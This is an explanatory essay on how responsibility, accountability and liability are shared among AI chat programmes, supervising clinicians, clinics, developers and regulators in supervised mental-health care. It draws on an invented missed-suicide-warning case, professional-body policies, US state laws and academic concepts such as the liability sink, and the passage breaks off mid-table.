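# How responsibility is shared between AI systems, clinicians and patients in supervised digital care

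## How supervised digital care works and what sharing responsibility means

In supervised digital care, an AI system talks with a patient or makes a decision about one, and a licensed clinician has the task of overseeing it. Developers have built such systems to take a medical history before a consultation, renew prescriptions and keep in touch with people between therapy sessions. Patients in weekly psychotherapy spend only one of their roughly 112 waking hours each week in a session (Kabrel, Stade and colleagues, 2026, *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*). Many people also turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for support, but this is not supervised digital care because no clinician oversees the chatbots.

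### The missed-warning case

In an invented case, a man takes an antidepressant and sees his psychiatrist every six weeks. Between appointments he uses his clinic's chat programme, which asks about his mood, sleep and side effects. It sends the psychiatrist a summary every Monday and alerts an on-call clinician when it classifies a message as a sign of suicide risk. Late one Tuesday the man writes that he has been giving his things away so that nobody has to deal with them later. The programme classifies this as tidying up, congratulates him on getting organised and sends no alert. On Friday an ambulance takes him to hospital after a suicide attempt, which he survives. The summary the psychiatrist opens on Monday describes him as more organised that week.

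Five parties were involved. The patient wrote the message and did not use the programme's button to ask for a human. The psychiatrist supervised as the clinic had arranged. The clinic, the care organisation here, chose the programme, decided who receives alerts and set how much time the psychiatrist has for reading. The developer built the programme and set the threshold at which a message counts as a sign of risk. A regulator allowed the product onto the market, or did not regulate it because the developer sold it as a wellness app.

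"The regulator" refers to several bodies, which do not all oversee the same party. For Britain, *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* cites a parliamentary briefing that lists the medicines regulator, the institute that assesses treatments, the inspectorate of care services, and data protection and equality law, with gaps over who is responsible for safety once a tool enters routine care. In the United States, *Governing AI for Mental Health* finds that some state laws regulate what clinicians may do with AI and hold them responsible when treatment causes harm, others regulate the technology as a consumer product, and some states combine the two. The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the developer (the "provider") and the care organisation (the "deployer"). According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, the developer carries the main burden for the product's safety,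 and the care organisation must assign oversight to a person with the competence, training and authority for it. The psychiatrist's only role in this scheme is to be that person, and she must oversee a system that neither she nor, often, the clinic can verify independently.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between responsibility, accountability and liability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility covers a party's duties and its causal role in an outcome. Accountability is the obligation to explain, document and answer for how the party met those duties. Liability means the legal consequences after harm, usually payment of damages.

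A party can have one without the others. The developer's threshold let the message through, so the developer helped cause what followed, and if it tested the threshold poorly, it also failed in a duty. If a friend had rung on Wednesday and the man had told her everything, the developer's failure would be the same, but there would be no injury to sue over, so the developer would have responsibility without liability. If neither law nor contract obliges the developer to keep its records and open them, nobody can make it explain the threshold, and it has responsibility without accountability.

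The psychiatrist is in nearly the opposite position, because she answers for the supervision but may have contributed almost nothing to what happened. She never saw the message, did not choose the threshold and had no alert to act on. She will still have to tell the clinic's inquiry, and perhaps her licensing board, what she read and when. Whether she neglected a duty depends on whether a competent psychiatrist would have accepted a Monday summary as her only information about this patient, which the case leaves open.

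Liability can also arise where nobody failed in a duty. Madeira and colleagues note that the revised EU Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software. Under strict liability, a maker is liable for a defective product however careful it was, so the developer might have to pay for harm caused by a defective threshold that it had tested conscientiously. A court may treat regulatory compliance as evidence of reasonable conduct, but a clinic can still use an approved product negligently, for instance by introducing it with no training and no escalation route.

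Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* that AI can affect a decision without moral or legal agency, because it changes what the patient and clinician see and how much authority they give to a recommendation. The programme's role is only causal, though. It can't owe a duty, answer an inquiry or pay damages, so any responsibility assigned to "the AI" must fall to a person or organisation. Much of the dispute about supervised digital care is over which one.

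### Four ways to supervise

What the psychiatrist could have prevented depends on how the clinic arranges her supervision. There are four basic arrangements, which clinics can combine.

Under prior review the clinician approves each AI decision before it takes effect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system built this way. An AI called g-AMIE interviews the patient but gives no individual medical advice. A primary care physician then opens the case, edits the proposed message to the patient, and either authorises sending it or arranges a consultation instead. The physician sees all the advice while it is still a draft and can in principle stop any error in it. (Whether physicians notice the errors is another matter, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.)

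Prior review suits decisions that can wait a little, such as a diagnosis or a refill, but it suits conversation badly. If every reply at eleven at night had to wait for a psychiatrist, the programme would be of little use between appointments, a drawback that *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) also stresses. Prior review can also miss omissions, such as the programme's mistake on Tuesday. Even if the clinic had asked the psychiatrist to approve every alert before it went out, she would have received nothing, because the programme raised no alert. Prior review catches a missing action only if the clinician reads the conversation as well as the proposed output.

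In full retrospective review, the clinician checks every decision after it has taken effect. The psychiatrist would have seen Tuesday's message if she had read the conversations themselves rather than the programme's summaries. How soon she reads them matters as much as whether she reads them all. She would have two days to ring the man if she read the message on Wednesday morning, but none if she waited until Monday. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) ask whether staff in such arrangements detect errors while they can still correct them.

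In sampled review, the clinician reads only a fraction of the cases. If the clinic samples one conversation in twenty, any given conversation has a 5% chance of being read. Sampling can show how often the system errs, so that the developer can fix it for later patients, but it is slow to detect rare errors. If one conversation in a thousand contains a missed warning, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including one.

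With escalation only, the clinician sees only the cases flagged by a rule or raised by the patient or another professional. Kabrel and colleagues say that every conversational system in mental health care must, as a baseline, recognise signs of acute risk, respond at once with safety messages and crisis resources, and automatically escalate to a designated clinical contact. They add that nobody has yet developed comprehensive, empirically validated protocols for this. The invented clinic relied on escalation plus a weekly summary. Its psychiatrist could not prevent anything because the step that should have alerted her failed, and she could not tell a week with a missed warning from a week with no warnings.

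A pilot in Utah uses all four. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, has an AI system renew existing prescriptions for stable patients, including common medicines for depression and anxiety. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, a licensed clinician reviews the first 250 requests before they are completed, the next 1,000 are reviewed afterward, and random samples are then reviewed every month. Signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy trigger immediate review by a clinician, and patients can ask for a human at any time.

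### In the loop and on the loop

Researchers usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who decides each case, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when needed. The clinician is in the loop under prior review and on the loop in the other three arrangements.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), as summarised in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), distinguishes humans in the loop from humans on the loop by their causal roles. A human in the loop is constitutive because the process yields no output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, standing outside the normal causal chain but able to prevent, modify or override its output, either in real time or by reading logs at intervals. On this account, oversight, properly speaking, happens on the loop, and a physician whose signature the process requires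 is in effect part of the process.

Usage elsewhere is much looser. Kabrel and colleagues apply "in the loop" to any design in which a qualified clinician keeps responsibility for the patient and the AI makes no clinically consequential decision alone. They include a therapist who reads a summary before the next session. Poursoltan and colleagues would describe a clinician who reviews conversations afterwards as "on the loop", and they have a separate category, "automated", for systems that carry out a task at scale and pass on the cases that meet set criteria. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* defines the human in the loop by role. Where the AI serves as therapy, that human is the licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors its effectiveness and manages adverse events.

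So the clinic in the missed-warning case could say, with some justification, that it had kept a human in the loop. But withholding an alert is arguably a clinically consequential decision too, and the programme made it with no human involved. If it is, hardly any system that filters what the clinician sees fits Kabrel and colleagues' description.

### Co-regulation and its other names

Here, co-regulation means that the AI system, the clinician and the patient each check the others and share responsibility for safety. The word has two older meanings. In regulatory theory, it refers to government and industry making rules together. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) describes a mechanism in which a legislative act sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or non-governmental organisations, with achieving them. In psychology,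 it refers to people steadying each other's emotions, as a caregiver and an infant do.

The literature on AI already uses "co-regulation" in its psychological sense. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that anxious, depressed or lonely users may experience immediate "affective co-regulation" with an empathetic AI agent. This can work against mutual checking. The programme's friendly reply on Tuesday may well have soothed the man, which would have given him less reason to press the button for a human.

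Co-regulation, in the sense of mutual checking among AI systems, clinicians and patients, does not seem to have an established definition. Di Palma and colleagues come closest, describing a "triadic" interaction of patient, clinician and AI within an organisation, with "distributed accountability" for the outcomes. They deny that the AI is an equal moral partner. In their framework, clinicians must verify important outputs and document their reasoning, while organisations must configure and monitor the system, train staff and maintain escalation routes. They based the framework on 21 sources, coded by one author, and propose it as an idea to be tested.

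Other writers describe responsibility as shared but differ on who shares it. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss "shared accountability" among developers, health systems, care providers and administrators. Their 19 focus-group participants at the Texas Medical Center disagreed on whether the care provider should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI. In a cardiology interview study, *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, mostly patients raised "shared responsibility", either between patients and professionals or between professionals and developers. Few authors have said how clinicians and technologists should divide responsibility, according to the study.

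Several checks make care safer only if they can fail separately. In an invented example, the programme misses 10 of every 100 warnings, and the psychiatrist, reading the same messages, would also miss 10. If she reads every message and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same warning about once in 100. If she reads only the messages the programme flags, she never sees the 10 warnings it missed and misses 9 of the other 90, so 19 of the 100 warnings lead to no help.

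### Where the research places responsibility

The broadest term in use is human-AI collaboration, which covers any set-up in which people and AI systems jointly contribute to a healthcare task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results. It includes 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, selected from 17,463 records.

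Accountability comes up in 27 of the 140 papers. Thirteen papers agree that the clinician remains responsible, even where AI improves performance, and some of them justify this by the present limits of AI's reliability and explainability. Two papers point out that clinicians keep the responsibility in principle even though influence over the decision spreads to vendors, developers, implementers and the people who design the workflow. Strong and colleagues call this a "responsibility-control mismatch", and the psychiatrist with her Monday summary is a fair example.

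The count of thirteen papers to two reflects stated positions and does not show that the majority arrangement is safer. The review found that studies often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test them. Of the 140 studies, 88 concern diagnostic interpretation, where a radiologist or other specialist typically examines the same image as the AI. The psychiatrist did not have the evidence in front of her in this way, so a rule that is reasonable for reading images may not suit a chat programme used at night. Arguments based on AI's present limits also weaken as the systems improve, unlike arguments based on professional duty.

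The reviewed papers did not treat a human in the loop as a sufficient safeguard. The most common proposal, made in 24 papers, was to make the AI's reasoning accessible to clinicians. Fourteen proposed better training, and eleven proposed routine ways to contest or override an output. Only six proposed frameworks that set roles and escalation routes, and six proposed recording when and how AI influenced a decision. Explanations help a clinician who has an output to look at, but on Tuesday night there was no output. A named person with the duty to read the conversations, or a log of the messages that fell just short of the threshold, would have been more useful.

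## The view that the supervising clinician must stay answerable

The bodies that license American doctors hold that the clinician remains responsible for care that involves AI, a view also found in several papers in Strong and colleagues' review. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose 69 member boards license and discipline physicians, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* as its policy on AI. The policy describes the physician as "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI, as for any other tool, and accountable for any harm that follows. FSMB still listed it as its AI policy in September 2026.

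### The case for one answerable person

Suppose the family of the man in the missed-warning case asks why nobody rang him. The developer can point to thresholds and the clinic to staffing, and each can blame the other with some justification. On this view, the family should have to go to only one person, the psychiatrist, whose name they already know and who owes them an explanation whoever else was at fault. In the talk *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, Sherman (2026), an FSMB lawyer giving his personal views, recommends that every output of an AI tool have a named human accountable for it.

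Unlike a court, a licensing board could act even if the man had come to no harm. It could examine how the psychiatrist supervised the programme and restrict or suspend her licence. But it has power only over her. FSMB states that boards regulate physicians, not their tools, and Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence. If the clinician does not answer for the AI's work, the board has nobody to question. Other regulators fill this gap only partly. As Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the US Food and Drug Administration oversees health care AI only when the software meets the definition of a medical device.

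The risk of losing her licence gives a physician a reason to check again, but software can't be usefully blamed or disciplined because it loses nothing if it is suspended. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide for psychiatric teams, therefore treats AI as able to inform care but not responsible for it.

The remaining argument is that only a clinician can judge the patient's situation as a whole. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) applies this argument to prescription renewal. Someone has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether blood tests are overdue and whether side effects have appeared, even though renewal looks like paperwork. The request itself may not contain the answers.

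Progress in AI could undercut this argument. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports on a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that AI alone will probably provide better care in "cognitive medical functions" than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. The viewpoint's authors include a health-AI company's chief executive and a venture capitalist. If they are right, a clinician's corrections could make some decisions worse. This would not affect the arguments from explanation, licensing and discipline.

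### What the professional bodies ask for

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) says that the more closely a tool's work resembles the practice of medicine, the more its user must answer to the board. A program that renews antidepressants should therefore get far more scrutiny than one that books appointments.

A physician who follows an AI recommendation must have her own rationale. If she doubles a dose only because the system recommended it, she may have fallen below the standard of care even if the patient improves. If she rejects the recommendation, she should record why, and her reason should generally be that following it would have breached that standard. She can't ignore the output, because the record must show how she used it. She must also be able to explain the diagnosis and the options to the patient without relying on the AI, and to disclose when and how she used it.

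The guidance also gives other parties duties. Hospitals and insurers that select tools should train physicians, give them performance reports and review the tools regularly, and developers should build tools that boards can audit. But boards can't enforce these duties against companies they don't license. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, observed that responsibility stays with the doctor even when the hospital supplies the AI.

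These rules fit a tool that proposes something to a physician, who then decides. Sherman thinks they start to fit less well when a system orders, renews or replies without a human reviewing each step. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) announces a group that will draft recommendations, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. The group's report is due in April 2027.

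The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, agrees that physicians should stay in charge but differs on who should be liable. Under policies it adopted in June 2026, AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The association also wants regulations to require that physicians lead any use of AI in health care, Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. In November it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, according to Bettelheim. Organisations that require a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

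A physicians' association has an obvious interest in shielding physicians from liability, but the position is still coherent, because a physician can owe a board an explanation of her decision while the vendor pays for a defect in its product. The position is harder to defend when she could have noticed the defect. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes October 2026 guidance in which the AMA assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test, physicians who insist on the final say should carry more of the accountability when they had the information they needed to exercise it. The same guidance lets an AI system's clinical authority grow with evidence, which is in tension with the June policy against autonomous decision-makers.

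### The analogy with supervising trainees

Sherman thinks most of the questions a board should ask about an AI tool are ones it already asks about any delegated task. Medicine has long allowed one person to do the work while another answers for it. The council that accredits American residency programmes distinguishes three levels of supervision, from closest to loosest: the supervisor is with the trainee and the patient, is elsewhere but available to help, or reviews the care afterwards. Trainees gain independence as their supervisors see what they can do. Physician assistants are qualified and hold their own licences, but many states still require a physician to supervise or collaborate with them, often by telephone.

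A supervisor must therefore know what the other person can do, delegate nothing beyond it and be reachable when something goes wrong. She can be at fault for a mistake she did not witness, because she may have been wrong to delegate the task at all. The guide for psychiatric teams lists negligent delegation as a risk that clinicians should learn about. This reasoning is a good answer to the complaint that the psychiatrist never saw Tuesday's message. She had agreed to let a programme detect suicide risk, so she can fairly be asked what she knew about how often it missed a warning.

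The analogy with supervising trainees is weaker for individual outputs, partly because there are so many of them. A physician with a few trainees can hear about every new patient on the same day. In a hypothetical clinic where 400 patients each send the programme ten messages a day, a supervisor who spent ten seconds on each message would need just over eleven hours to read all 4,000.

A trainee who is unsure can leave the room and telephone a supervisor while the patient waits. The programme answered the man within seconds, so a psychiatrist available by telephone could have helped only if the programme had been built to stop and call her. Good trainees also know roughly when they are out of their depth, and supervisors rely on this more than on catching every error themselves. Sherman suggests that boards ask whether a tool's user can tell when the tool is uncertain.

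A developer can replace a model overnight without telling the supervising clinician, whose experience is then of a system no longer in use. A trainee, by contrast, remains the same person from month to month. Sherman recommends regular reviews because performance drifts as the model and the patients change. A stricter version of the trainee analogy would require notice of every significant update and a return to close supervision after it, as for a new member of staff.

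Trainees and physician assistants can lose their positions or licences, so the clinician who supervises them is not the only person answerable for their work. When she supervises an AI system, she may be the only person the licensing board can discipline. Supporters of this view see that as a reason to hold her more firmly to account, but it also means she bears some blame that would otherwise have fallen on a human assistant.

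### The augmented clinician in psychiatry

In *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, Ruan, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by delegating less to AI. They argue that AI should be the clinician's subordinate partner, not an autonomous therapist. In their framework, AI analyses data and recognises patterns, while the clinician does the work that needs empathy and ethical judgement and keeps ultimate authority and accountability for every clinical decision. Clinicians must be able to examine the AI's reasoning, and patients must give informed consent to its use within the therapeutic relationship.

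For a patient with depression, the AI would combine health records, laboratory results and intake questionnaires into a brief on risks, other possible conditions and treatment options. The clinician would read it before the session and spend the session on the patient's experience. Ruan and colleagues base this division of labour on the therapeutic alliance, the trust and shared purpose between therapist and patient, which they call the most robust predictor of successful treatment. They argue that AI can imitate an understanding of someone's perspective but can't share their feelings.

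They are stricter than FSMB about opaque systems. They consider a recommendation clinically invalid if the clinician can't understand and defend it, however accurate the system is. FSMB would allow black box tools if the physician can offer a reasonable interpretation of the output and explain why acting on it meets the standard of care. The stricter rule fits answerability better, because it is hard for clinicians to answer for reasoning they can't examine. But FSMB's rule is closer to ordinary practice. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, and they defend the decision with trial results and blood tests.

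The article is a perspective piece and reports no trial of the model. Whether clinicians would gain more time with patients depends on how long checking takes, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it could become a burden. They would also prohibit AI from delivering therapy or responding to crises autonomously, and would have alerts sent to a human professional. The programme in the missed-warning case was meant to send such alerts, but it also replied on its own to a man in danger, which this model would not permit.

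### State laws on AI therapy

Illinois has put a similar position into law. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

The Act permits that professional to use AI for two kinds of support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and general messages that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support includes keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track progress and finding outside services. If the AI uses a recorded or transcribed session for supplementary support, the professional must first tell the client in writing what the AI will do and why, and the client must consent.

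The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans, but only if the professional reviews and approves them. The professional is fully responsible for all interactions, outputs and uses of data. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

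The Act forbids AI to communicate therapeutically with clients directly and makes no exception for supervised systems. This is stricter than the description by Ruan and colleagues, who say it bans AI from "therapeutic communication" without licensed oversight. The Act protects patients from poorly supervised AI therapy partly by banning well-supervised AI therapy too. A psychotherapist in Illinois who ran a programme like the one in the missed-warning case would probably break the law, even if she read the transcripts carefully. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It may also not cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as therapy. The man in the missed-warning case could then still have written his message to a chatbot late at night, but no clinician would have been supervising it.

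Nevada's law, Assembly Bill 406, took effect in July 2025 and places more of the burden on companies. They may not supply an AI system programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it, or suggest that one can provide such care. Clinicians may not use AI to deliver care directly to patients. They may use it for administrative work but must check its output. Illinois, by comparison, leaves room for an AI-drafted treatment plan that a professional approves.

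Other states have moved towards looser supervision. By June 2026, according to Sherman, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted health-care "sandboxes", which let companies test AI under modified rules, and seven more states had bills pending. In Utah, the state's AI office authorised AI prescription renewals, so the body that disciplines physicians did not decide whether the arrangement was safe. Sherman also notes proposals for federal law to restrict state regulation of AI, which could affect medical boards because they take their authority from state statutes.

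### What staff in one NHS trust thought

In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) asked 40 hospital staff who work with AI about responsibility. The participants were 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators, all from one National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands. Twenty-five gave individual interviews of about 45 to 60 minutes, and fifteen joined focus groups.

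Twenty-eight of the 40 participants (70%) thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought that developers or the institution should share accountability. At least 11 participants must have held both views, so some of those who wanted clinicians to bear primary responsibility did not want them to be solely accountable.

Half of the participants warned against overreliance or wanted staff to review AI outputs before acting on them. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for wrong advice would fall on the developers. Another expected patients to blame the doctor if an imaging system recommended an invasive test that proved unnecessary. A developer wanted an agreed way to decide whether the user or the algorithm had made the error when a patient was badly prioritised. Administrators described logging each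 recommendation and whether staff followed it, but clinicians worried that the trust's procedure for investigating serious incidents did not use these logs. Without them, an inquiry may have little to examine except the clinician's notes.

The study by Nouis and colleagues has limited bearing on AI that talks to patients. About two-thirds of participants discussed diagnostic tools and the rest operational ones, such as dashboards for managing beds. Seventeen of the 28 clinicians were laboratory scientists or technicians, and only six were doctors. The researchers interviewed no patients, so the study can't show whether patients want one answerable person. Nouis and colleagues also warn that junior staff may have held back in focus groups with senior colleagues.

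### Answerable without control

Critics object that the view makes clinicians answer for things they can't control, which turns them into what legal writers call a liability sink. The psychiatrist's licence gives the board power over her, but that doesn't improve the programme. Holding her responsible might even make care less safe if a developer can rely on her signature instead of fixing the fault.

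Holders of this view reply that a clinician can decline to use a tool, reject its advice or withhold her signature. Under FSMB's guidance, a clinician who chooses to use an AI tool accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Withholding a signature can give her real control under prior review, although experiments cast doubt on how often reviewers notice errors.

Employed clinicians may be less free to refuse. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that, under its November policy, the AMA also seeks protection from liability for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, which suggests that refusal still carries legal risk. The AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 85% of physicians in its annual survey want to be consulted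 or directly involved when their organisation adopts AI. The FSMB itself spent two years examining how employers and other third parties influence clinical judgement, including through restrictive employment arrangements, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence* (2026).

Refusal also has to come early enough. Nobody asked the psychiatrist to sign anything on Tuesday, so she had nothing to refuse that day. She could have refused earlier, when the clinic proposed that she supervise the programme through a weekly summary. She could have asked for daily transcripts, fewer patients or test results showing how many warnings the programme missed, and declined the role without them. It is reasonable to hold her answerable for that choice if the clinic gave her the information and would have accepted a refusal. If the clinic withheld the test results, or would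 have dismissed her for refusing, it bears most of the responsibility for the arrangement.

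## The view that developers and care organisations must share responsibility

People who want developers and care organisations to share responsibility think each party should answer for a risk to the extent that it could have reduced that risk. In the missed-warning case, this would shift much of the responsibility from the psychiatrist to the developer and the clinic.

The American Medical Association also bases accountability partly on control. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and wants each to be accountable for its own part.

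### Four accounts of misplaced or missing blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system protects the technology by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

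Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, see the same pattern in medicine. IBM's Watson for Oncology read a cancer patient's record and ranked the possible treatments. An IBM consultant said that it made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do, which left the doctor responsible for following a bad recommendation. Yet care organisations buy such systems because they can process more information than a doctor can, so the doctor may have no good way to tell when the system is wrong.

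Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a legal version of the argument in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat from a system. In their example, an AI system recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the clinician must accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. Guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in England still gives her the final decision, and she may be legally accountable for it.

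Under English law, patients also have a practical reason to sue the clinician first. They need less evidence to show negligence than to prove a defect in opaque software, and the clinician's employer can usually pay. Lawton and colleagues see a similar problem with self-driving cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything, but a British driver would probably still be liable. Lawton declares an interest as "a potential liability sink"; he heads clinical AI at Bradford's teaching hospitals.

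The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than simply blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group.

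The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control its behaviour. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, its maker may be unable to predict that behaviour even in principle, so blaming the maker would be unfair. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

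Elish and Lawton et al. both describe blame that falls on the wrong person. Elish's moral crumple zone includes moral and public blame, while Lawton et al.'s liability sink concerns legal liability. If newspapers blamed the psychiatrist for the man's suicide attempt but nobody sued her, she would be in a moral crumple zone without being a liability sink. Thompson's problem would arise if the developer, the clinic and the psychiatrist had each made a small mistake that would not have caused harm alone. Matthias's gap could exist even if everyone had acted carefully and an inquiry had every record, because nobody could have predicted that the programme would mistake this message for tidying up.

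An inquiry can move blame from the wrong person to the right one, and a clinic can give each of many small tasks an owner. Neither step closes a true responsibility gap, where someone would have to accept responsibility without having been at fault. Supervised digital care probably has fewer true gaps than Matthias's argument suggests. The developer could not have predicted this particular mistake, but it could predict that the programme would miss some warnings and estimate how many by testing it. If the developer sells the programme and the clinic relies on it, both knowing this, then both can fairly be asked what they arranged for the patients whose warnings it would miss.

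### Sharing moral responsibility and its cost

Smith and colleagues want developers to accept part of the moral responsibility for harm to patients. They distinguish a forward-looking duty, such as a clinician's duty of care, from backward-looking responsibility for harm that results from failing in a duty. They argue that developers take on a duty of care too, because they build AI systems to influence decisions about patients. In their view, a person bears backward-looking responsibility only if they were free to act otherwise and the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

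Developers are free in this sense because nobody forces them to sell software to hospitals. Clinicians are less clearly free. They can ignore the software, but Smith and colleagues describe how pressure to use it can build up. For example, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence may advise that a system can be used, and then the hospital buys it, the doctor's insurer expects her to use it and the patient asks for it. She can still refuse, but she would have to justify her refusal to all of them.

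Smith and colleagues argue that it matters who is held responsible even when the clinician's employer compensates the patient, as usually happens in a hospital. A lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally even if she pays nothing, they say, and suing her gives the developer no incentive to make its system safer than it needs to be to make a profit. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in an accident can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning what went wrong can help them and prevent a repeat, but they can't learn much if nobody can explain the error.

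Accepting moral responsibility would by itself have little effect on a developer. In a 2020 proposal described by Lawton and colleagues, Smith and Fotheringham therefore suggest that clinicians and developers share an insurance scheme, based on actuarial estimates, that covers harm related to AI. If all developers paid the same premium, a careless one would save nothing by improving its product, so premiums would have to rise with a product's record of harm.

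Pooling would also leave the clinician to accept or reject what the machine recommends, a role Lawton and colleagues would prefer to change. An AI system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient without recommending one, or it could join a three-way conversation with the patient and the clinician. The clinician would then weigh several opinions, much as she does in a team meeting, and could more reasonably accept liability for a decision she understood. This doesn't help when a patient messages the programme and no clinician is in the conversation.

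Smith and colleagues wrote about systems that advise clinicians and need not interact with patients. Their argument is stronger for supervised digital care. IBM could say that Watson only informed a doctor's decision, but the developer of the chat programme can't say this about a reply that went straight to the patient.

### Layered accountability in psychiatry

Madeira and colleagues propose a more detailed division for European psychiatry, which they call layered accountability. Each party answers mainly for what it designs, introduces, governs or directly influences. Developers answer for design, testing, performance claims and safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Care organisations answer for choosing the system, testing it locally, training staff, monitoring it and arranging escalation. Clinicians answer for their judgement about the individual patient. This includes asking whether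 the patient resembles the people the system was built and tested for, and recording why they followed or overrode the system in a high-stakes decision.

They compare shared responsibility with three other models of liability. If the law protects clinicians who reasonably rely on a certified system, they may stop questioning it. If the law treats AI as a tool and leaves the clinician fully liable, which is close to the FSMB's position, companies can pass on the risks of systems they control. A no-fault compensation fund may help patients but gives companies less reason to prevent harm unless regulators also enforce safety rules.

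Fear of liability can also change how clinicians treat patients. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively to protect themselves from complaints and lawsuits. The survey was not about AI, and psychiatrists in other countries may behave differently, but it gives some reason to worry about Italy's 2025 AI law, which affirms human responsibility for clinical decisions. Madeira and colleagues think the law could leave clinicians with extensive responsibility unless there is recourse against defective systems and negligent organisations.

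Developers, care organisations and clinicians can all contribute to the same failure. If a system that writes psychiatric notes subtly changes their tone, the developer may have provided too few safeguards, the hospital may have failed to audit the system, and the clinician may have failed to check an important record. But if a hospital requires its psychiatrists to use an opaque suicide-risk tool that it never tested locally, the main failure is probably the hospital's.

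The table below applies the model to the missed-warning case. Madeira and colleagues describe layers for developers, care organisations and clinicians, and the last row extends their reasoning to the regulator.

| Party | What it controls | Its duty | Record that shows the duty was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The programme's design and the threshold for an alert | Test the programme on indirect as well as explicit signs of suicide risk, and tell the clinic how many it misses | Test results, including the miss rate, for the version in use that Tuesday |
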